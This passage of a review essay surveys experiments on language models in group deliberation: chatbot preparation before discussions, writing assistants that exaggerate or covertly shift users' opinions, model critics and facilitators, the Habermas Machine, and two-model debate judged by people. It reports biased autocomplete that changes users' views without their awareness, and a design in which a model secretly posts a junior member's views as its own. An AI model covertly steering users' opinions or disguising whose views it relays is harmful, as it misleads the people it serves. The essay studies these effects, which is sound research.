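A more awkward problem is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, served as both chatbot and scorer, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. When the researchers had another Google model score all the messages, the two models' group scores correlated closely (0.88). Human raters checked only 108 messages. Their total scores correlated 0.70 with Gemma's, but their scores for respect for affected groups correlated only 0.05, partly because most messages got the same score. Human ratings of whole discussions would better show whether people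 notice the improvement.

### Groups with and without an opponent

In 303 of the groups, at least one member initially supported the policy and another opposed it. The chatbot helped most in these groups (d = 0.38 over the video and 0.30 over the written exercise). In the 88 groups without this split, it made almost no difference (d = 0.04 over the video).

This is what we would expect from the argumentative theory, but the contrast is less certain than it looks. There were so few one-sided groups that their data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.27 points to a gain of 0.32, a range that includes the gain in the divided groups. Also, most of the one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

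The one-sided groups are a clear example of group polarisation. Li and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the neutral midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 3. In ten minutes of discussion, members of one-sided groups became 0.32 points more extreme, while members of divided groups hardly changed. This happened after all three activities, so seven minutes of thinking about the other side did not replace having someone from the other side in the group. The increase was smallest among chatbot users (0.24 points, against 0.36 after the video), but that difference could easily be chance.

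Thinking alone had a smaller polarising effect. Before the discussion, people who had done the written exercise were 0.13 points more extreme than people who had watched the video (d = 0.14). Mercier and Sperber would predict this, but it is striking because the exercise told people to consider an opponent's reasoning. However, the effect is small, comes from one of many exploratory comparisons, and had vanished by the end of the discussion. Chatbot users fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so it is too early to say that the chatbot prevents the effect.

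The same people also felt they understood the policy less well. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain how things work, and notice the gaps when they try. Nearly 42% of those who did the written exercise admitted a gap, twice the share among chatbot users. This humility did not make their views milder on average, and people who admitted a gap did not have better discussions afterward.

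### Minds that change before the meeting

Chatbot users were more likely to change their minds before they met their group.

| Preparation | Changed their rating while preparing | Average movement while preparing (points) | Average movement from start to finish (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written exercise | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

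During the discussion, people who had used the chatbot moved less than people who had watched the video, 0.55 points compared with 0.70. Overall, people in the three conditions moved about equally far. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot led people to rehearse the discussion in their heads, so that they got part of its effect early, and that the others caught up once they had talked.

If so, the chatbot did some of the group's work in advance. Someone who has already heard an obvious objection can drop a weak reason or find a better one, and the group can spend its ten minutes on something harder. The higher scores for chatbot groups are consistent with this. It would also explain why, before the discussion, chatbot users felt more empathy for opponents than people who had done the written exercise.

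But when a member changes her mind in private, the group may lose the chance to check her reasoning. If Sarah gives up an argument for Soho after talking to a chatbot, Martin never hears the argument or why she dropped it. He might have known that the chatbot's objection was wrong. And if the chatbot raises the same objection with everyone, the members' opinions become less independent before they meet.

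The experiment shows little sign that the chatbot steered people's opinions, since opinions moved in the same overall direction however people had prepared. Enough disagreement also remained after preparation for discussion to change opinions. Even chatbot users' opinions moved further while they talked to other people than while they prepared, which supports Landemore and Mercier against the view that private reflection accounts for most of the change. The gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by 0.56 points during discussion after the chatbot, 0.45 after the written exercise and 0.37 after the video. Whether that narrowing is good depends on whether the members were converging on a better view, which the ratings don't measure.

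Everyone in a given group prepared the same way, so we also don't know what happens when only one member has used the chatbot. She might improve the whole discussion, or she might just be better at getting the others to agree with her.

### When the model does the writing

Li and colleagues stress that their chatbot was built to ask neutral questions, while ordinary assistants mostly answer questions. People also ask assistants to write for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a person's case when a model writes it.

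In one study's main experiment, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the models' paragraphs. They preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

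On a 100-point scale, readers who did not know about the AI rated writers 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative when the model had helped with the writing. Writers also seemed more alike. Those who had sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already sounded sure gained fewer than 3. These changes were roughly half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from a rating or a list.

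In a written discussion, this could hide which members have doubts. If Martin says he is unsure about the commute, Sarah knows to question him about it, but if a model has made all his points sound equally firm, she has to find the weak one herself. In a separate experiment, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more, giving them about 1.6p more out of a 20p stake. In another, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive, but only where the model had changed readers' impressions a lot.

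Warning writers about these changes did not make them edit more or choose the model's version less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Röttger and colleagues had more success generating several versions and picking the one that a trained program predicted would best match the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by about half, but people liked the chosen versions less, partly because those versions also sounded less confident and clear.

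A model can also make an argument blander. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may already have cared less about the question. But the researchers also had models edit 86 student essays from 2021, whose writers had no say in how much the model did. Even when told to correct only the grammar, models changed what some essays argued. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The edited version turned this doubt into a condition by adding that America would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

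The two results conflict less than they seem to. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to express, and it expressed that position more strongly. When people ask an open question and let a model write the answer, they may get a balanced survey of views instead. In both cases, what the group hears differs from what the member thinks.

### Opinions that follow the writing

A writing assistant can also change the writer's own opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one answer, and both their posts and their later opinions shifted towards that answer.

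Newer experiments suggest that writing contributes to this. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of the tests, which they could accept with a key press. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions, so seeing suggestions while writing may be enough to change people's views.

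The second experiment covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied being influenced. Warning people about the assistant's bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference.

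That is surprising because in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a few sentences of warning roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect. One possible reason is that a warned person can easily tell which arguments are the chatbot's and resist them, while a suggestion that finishes her own sentence is harder to separate from her own thinking. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the writing-assistant experiments could not identify why people's opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the assistant's arguments easier to recall.

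Both teams chose which side the assistant took. An assistant that favors one side could harm a divided group by moving all its members toward that side before they meet. Someone who asks for help with her own case would get suggestions for her side, which might make her more committed to it in the same way. None of these experiments had the writers discuss the issue afterward, so nobody knows whether their new opinions would survive an objection.

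### Asking early or late

A model that supplies arguments may do less harm if people have already found some of their own. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to help with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and had to write an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

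Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented claims.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Difference between arguments for and against, 30 minutes |
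|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did best and those who got it at the end did worst. Many of those who got it at the end said they had no time to use it properly. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. Each difference between the groups' 30-minute scores could be due to chance, but there is strong evidence that the effect of when people get the chatbot depends on how long they have.

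More time helped people who began alone because they kept finding arguments. With 30 minutes instead of 10, those who got the chatbot at the end produced 1.8 more arguments that it had not given them. The increase was less than 0.3 for people who had it from the start. In the 30-minute sessions, people who lost access after the first third had 20 minutes alone, as long as the late users had before getting the chatbot, but they seem to have made little use of that time. People who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes also remembered fewer of the documents than people without one.

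The last column shows myside bias, measured as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer. With 30 minutes, late users were less one-sided than people without a chatbot, although both groups gave about five arguments. Eight of the 48 late users first wrote only arguments against the offer, then added about two in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned.

Zhi and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and it is for someone deciding alone. The benefit to a group is less clear, because if another council member was going to argue for the offer anyway, the added points duplicate hers. People with late access did keep finding their own arguments, though, which gives a group more to discuss. Zhi and colleagues also cite earlier studies of mathematics lessons and creative writing in which later access worked better, so the pattern isn't limited to council decisions.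 But their participants wrote alone, and nobody argued with them afterwards.

### How far the three steps have evidence

De Jong and colleagues propose that before a discussion, people think alone, then use a model to strengthen their case, and then have the model challenge them. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence followed by a discussion, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

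Zhi and colleagues' results give some support for thinking alone before asking the model, provided that people have enough time. Someone with ten minutes before a meeting may do better to ask the model straight away. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the written exercise that people did alone did not improve the discussion. The experiment did not test thinking alone before using a chatbot, because the chatbot users started with it immediately after reading the briefing and rating the policy.

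The best evidence is for having the model challenge people. In Li and colleagues' study, questions from a model improved real discussions between people who disagreed, at least as measured by the index. But this was a mild version of the challenge, because they told their model not to press people with one objection after another. De Jong and colleagues would have the model play an opponent and go through the common objections.

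The evidence is weakest for the middle step. De Jong and colleagues want the model to improve the wording without changing the position, but Röttger and colleagues found that models tend to make the position look more extreme as they improve the wording. De Jong and colleagues also expect people to examine a well-expressed argument more closely. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer, but they responded with more trust and agreement. Those readers were not opponents in a discussion, who might have been more critical.

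No study has directly tested deliberate affirmation, the light sycophancy that is supposed to make people keener to defend their views. Li and colleagues' results can't support it, because they forbade their chatbot to praise or validate anyone's position. Their participants also seemed motivated enough without it, sending about nine messages each however they had prepared. The closest evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a model told to make users feel confident did less to bring opposing sides together. That is a reason to doubt that affirmation would help, though those users were making decisions alone, with no opponent to face.

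A small change to Li and colleagues' experiment would test whether affirmation works as de Jong and colleagues hope. Half the chatbots could praise the user's reasoning before asking the same questions, and the groups could discuss a problem with a right answer. If it does, the praised members should defend their answers more vigorously but still give up wrong ones when somebody shows them why they are wrong.

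## What happens when a model takes part in the discussion

Li and colleagues' chatbot stopped before the discussion began. A model that takes part in the discussion can object to what people say, help them find a position they all accept, or argue a case that someone else decides. Each of these roles changes who produces the arguments and who evaluates them.

| The model's job | Who produces the arguments | Who evaluates them |
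|---|---|---|
| Critic | People, with objections from the model | People, who judge the model's objections as well as one another's points |
| Mediator | People | People, who judge the model's draft or summary and sometimes one another's points |
| Opposed advocates | Two models, one for each side | A person who decides between them |

### Sincere and assigned dissent

From 1587 until 1983, the Catholic Church had an official called the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. A committee that agrees too readily can similarly ask one member to argue against its plan, whatever she really thinks. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that this works less well than sincere disagreement, though it seems an easy way to supply the disagreement that the argumentative theory requires.

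Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains Nemeth's own account of the experiments. In the first, groups of four decided how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, and the experimenters had scripted every argument a participant saw. Everyone favoured a low sum, except that in some groups one apparent member argued for a high one. She made the same arguments whether she was sincere or the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter then wrote down thoughts on both sides, while people who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own side.

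In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she argued, so she differed from a sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Even so, only sincere dissent led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind.

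Nemeth's results are discouraging for a model instructed to object, since everyone knows it is playing a part. De Jong and colleagues worry that people will find a model's arguments artificial, and people seem to react that way even to other people who are playing a part. The results also weaken the comparison with barristers, because a devil's advocate tries to convince the people she is arguing with, not a judge.

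Assigned dissent may still be useful despite these results. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, not correct answers, and a scripted accomplice can't respond to what people say. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, though they note that the more structured procedure could explain this. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that a devil's advocate made groups less likely to keep putting money into a failing option when the members already disagreed. An assigned critic may therefore help more when there is already real disagreement in the group.

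### Models that object

A person playing devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly or fear the group will turn on her. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped a model would avoid both problems. They had 120 groups of two or three people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw the prediction of a statistical program called RiskComp, and discussed the case with the group before making a final prediction. The group's decision was the majority's final prediction, and members earned a bonus if it was right.

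Some groups also had a critic that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The critic objected either to the majority's first prediction or to RiskComp's. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever somebody gave reasons for the position it had to argue against.

Of these four versions, only the critic that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved groups' accuracy, by about 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because if none of the four versions worked, at least one would still produce a p-value this low nearly one time in five. The critics that opposed the majority had no significant effect. Such a critic objects whether the majority is right or wrong, so it can help only if people reject its bad objections more often than its good ones.

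The critic always opposed RiskComp, which was correct on about 56% of the pool of cases the researchers drew from, so the critic was wrong more often than not. If the improvement is real, it didn't come from the critic being right, but the critic may have helped by making people look at the case again. Members of these groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, although their decisions were the most accurate.

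A critic could also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to say so. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups decided whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Instructions pushed the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide whether she got a bonus.

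Each group held one discussion with a model and one without. In half the groups, the model posted a gentle objection to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which the model reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this, so they couldn't tell the junior's opinions from the model's.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No model | Model's own objections | Model also passed on the junior's views |
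|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe disagreeing | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The model's own objections made juniors more satisfied. One said she was no longer the only one who stood out from the group. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which one junior said much the same, though another thought the model was not worth the effort if the decision would be the same anyway.

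Passing on juniors' views in secret backfired. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and felt less safe than when they had no protection. Nemeth's experiments suggest this happened because the system disguised their sincere dissent as a kind that people take less seriously. Nobody vouched for the arguments, and juniors couldn't openly defend them. Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

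Only 12 juniors used each version, and the tasks had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues couldn't determine whether either version led to better decisions. Across the experiment, about 80% of the decisions matched the seniors' preferences.

An assigned critic therefore only partly meets the theory's first condition, because it supplies opposing arguments but people may not treat them as real disagreement. Whether members share an interest in the truth depends on the group. Chiang's groups had a shared bonus for being right, while Lee's juniors had a reason to please the seniors. The model doesn't meet the third condition, since a critic that must always object can't accept a good reply. People can still learn from its objections, but not from its refusal to give in.

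### The Habermas Machine

A mediator looks for what people can agree on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It takes its name from the philosopher whose ideas lie behind the Discourse Quality Index, but its members never talk to each other. It works like this:

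1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft several possible statements of the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose among them.
4. The members read a draft and write criticisms of it.
5. The language model writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members judge the result.

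Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' opinions often moved closer together. The most successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British public.

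The procedure gives everyone an equal chance to contribute, which Lee's juniors didn't have. It also prevents a confident speaker from winning by talking more. But it removes the exchanges in which people test one another's reasons.

Suppose Sarah and Martin use the machine to choose their flat. Sarah writes that Soho would keep her out of the bad parts of town, and Martin writes that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. The machine might propose that they choose a flat in a safe area with a reasonable journey to work for both. When they argued face to face, they compared their two commutes. Neither could object to this draft, so they can agree on it without making that comparison, and they still don't know which flat to take.

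The procedure therefore lacks the feedback loop that Mercier and Landemore require of deliberation. A member's argument goes into a draft, and other members criticise the draft. Sarah may never learn that Martin had an answer to her point, and he may never learn that it was wrong.

People still produce one-sided arguments, but they mostly judge whether a statement is acceptable. The system also chooses drafts by predicted approval rather than truth, so if everyone in the group shares a false belief, a statement that repeats it should score well.

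The members start with real disagreement, as the theory requires, but the procedure rewards them for agreeing instead of for finding the truth. Many changed their minds, but nobody can say whether their new views were better, because the questions had no agreed answer. That may not matter much for a town council that needs a policy its residents can accept, but it would matter a good deal for a medical team choosing a diagnosis.

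### When each member knows something different

A model can also mediate a discussion between people, for example by summarising it or inviting a quiet member to speak. Two experiments have tested this kind of facilitator on hidden profile tasks, which have a correct answer that members have to find by combining what each of them knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. If each good fact about a city counts as +1 and each bad fact as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and in every member's set Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. A group that only compared preferences would immediately agree on Myloria, even though Eldoron was the better choice.

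People find these problems hard because they repeat the facts everybody has and tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Confirmation bias therefore hurts a group whose members all start with the same wrong preference, because nobody has a motive to bring up facts against it. If members start with different preferences, the same bias should bring out more facts.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested how initial disagreement affects group decisions when no language model takes part. They asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. When all the members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the right one. This rose to 26% when members disagreed but were all wrong, and to 62% when they disagreed and one of them preferred the right candidate. Groups that initially disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts,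 compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed.

The 26% is unusually good evidence for the argumentative theory because those groups gained from disagreement alone, with no member who already had the answer. But the first hidden-profile experiment, in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement, although its attempt to make members disagree had not worked very well.

Alsobay and colleagues compared groups with no facilitator to groups that had a one-time reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Both facilitators had to make sure everyone spoke and keep track of each city's advantages and disadvantages. Neither knew any of the facts in advance. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and often addressed quiet members by name.

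The model got people to talk. Groups with the model mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. But the groups with the model didn't choose better. Eldoron was the choice of 23% of them, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of groups with a human one. These differences could be due to chance.

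The groups seem to have failed mostly at evaluating the facts they shared. Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the facts its members mentioned. Of the groups with the model, 63% would have picked Eldoron. Many groups therefore mentioned enough facts to favor Eldoron but still chose the city they had liked at the start.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose between three candidates for an academic job. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so the groups began in disagreement, with one member leaning towards the best candidate. Everyone could earn a bonus if their group chose that candidate unanimously.

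Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the model wrote that kind of message. It wasn't given the candidates' qualities, so it couldn't tell people the answer. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

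| Experiment | How the members started | Correct without a model | Correct with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Agreed on a wrong option | 7% | – |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Disagreed, nobody right | 26% | – |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Disagreed, one or more right | 62% | – |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Facts favoured the same wrong option | 31% | 23% |
| Córdova and colleagues | Facts favoured different options, one of them right | 33% | 57% |

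Public and private messages worked equally well, and 26 of 46 groups answered correctly with each. People preferred the public messages, and some who got private ones complained that group members were receiving different messages.

The contrast between the two experiments fits the argumentative theory. A facilitator helped when the members had something to disagree about and a shared reason to get the answer right, and failed when they all leaned toward the same wrong answer and earned a flat fee. But the experiments also differed in the model, the size of the groups and the task, so any of these could explain the results. Alsobay's model wasn't told to play devil's advocate. Córdova and colleagues didn't test their three kinds of message separately, so the summaries alone may account for the benefit.

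Another reason for caution is that Córdova's experiment counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of these groups, two members may have been right without the model, which only helped persuade the third. Persuading the third member is still useful to a committee, but it isn't the same as discovering the answer.

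The sharing of facts can't explain the whole improvement either. Between them, the members held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of these without a model, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with public ones, and the first two figures are close enough that the difference could easily be chance. Yet private messages improved decisions as much as public ones did. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private messages may have helped people take seriously facts that went against their first preference. If so, the model improved how members evaluated the facts, which is where Alsobay's groups went wrong.

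The unaided groups in this experiment did no better than they would have by picking a candidate at random. Schulz-Hardt's unaided groups chose the right candidate 62% of the time when one member favoured that candidate, slightly more often than Córdova's groups did with a model. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but a model may help more when strangers type to each other for a few minutes than when people talk for half an hour.

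### Two models argue and a person decides

In the third arrangement, only the models argue. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The researchers took the right answers from fact-checks that compared the claims with scientific papers.

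The judges first gave their own answer and said how confident they were. Then they either read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, or heard from a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for one answer. Both formats had three rounds, the models could cite sources, and the judges could ask questions. The researchers assigned the adviser's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

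| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate, so debate had a clear advantage over the single adviser only for mainstream judges. For sceptical judges, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods could be due to chance.

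Debate helped the mainstream judges mainly by keeping those who started out right from switching to the wrong answer. Only 13% of them switched after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing a single adviser. In a debate, an opponent answered the misleading case, which judges on their own often failed to do. Judges who started out wrong did about equally well either way, with about 43% ending up right after a debate and 42% after hearing a single adviser.

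Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score to check whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. The score averages the squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. The adviser left them so overconfident that they would have scored better by always saying they were "50% sure", which gives a score of 0.25.

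This arrangement comes closest to restoring the theory's division of labour. Each debater searches for reasons on one side, as a person with a confirmation bias would, and attacks the reasons on the other. The judge only has to evaluate the arguments, which is what people do best, according to Mercier and Sperber. She also doesn't have to catch every false or misleading claim alone, and the experiments on persuasion suggest she would miss many. Debaters challenged claims with conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases, more often than single advisers did.

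The three conditions hold in an unusual way. The researchers guarantee disagreement by assigning the sides. The debaters have no common interest in the truth, since each has to win, but the judge wants to be right. The debaters never change their minds, so the debate helps only if good arguments can sway the judge. Courts work the same way, and this arrangement may explain why assigned dissent does less harm here than in Nemeth's groups. A judge doesn't need to win an advocate over. She also knows both sides are playing a part, so she has no reason to discount one more than the other.

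The comparison with a single adviser is harsher than it sounds, though, because few people would keep consulting an adviser that was wrong half the time. Rahman's figures make it possible to estimate how good an adviser would have to be. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer, and in about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability *r*, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

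0.84r + 0.37(1 − r)

This reaches the 70.1% that judges achieved after debates when *r* is about 0.70. The true threshold is probably lower, because people would trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. On questions a model mostly gets right, having it argue for its own best answer may therefore be more useful than a debate. Debate is worth the extra effort when the model is often wrong or when people have reason to doubt its honesty.

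The judge may not have to be a person either. When Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge debates as someone with a participant's background and beliefs would, it was right up to 78.5% of the time. Without those instructions, it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. If models were reliably better at both making and judging arguments, people would add little to accuracy, although they might still want to make the decision themselves.

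Unlike Nadia and Tom, Rahman's judges also had no chance to build a right answer out of two wrong ones. They had to choose between "true" and "false", which suits a factual claim but not a problem whose answer nobody has thought of yet. Since both debaters were copies of one model, they would probably overlook many of the same things. A judge who knew something neither debater did could raise it in a question. A group of judges could raise more and then argue about the answers, but Rahman's judges each decided alone.
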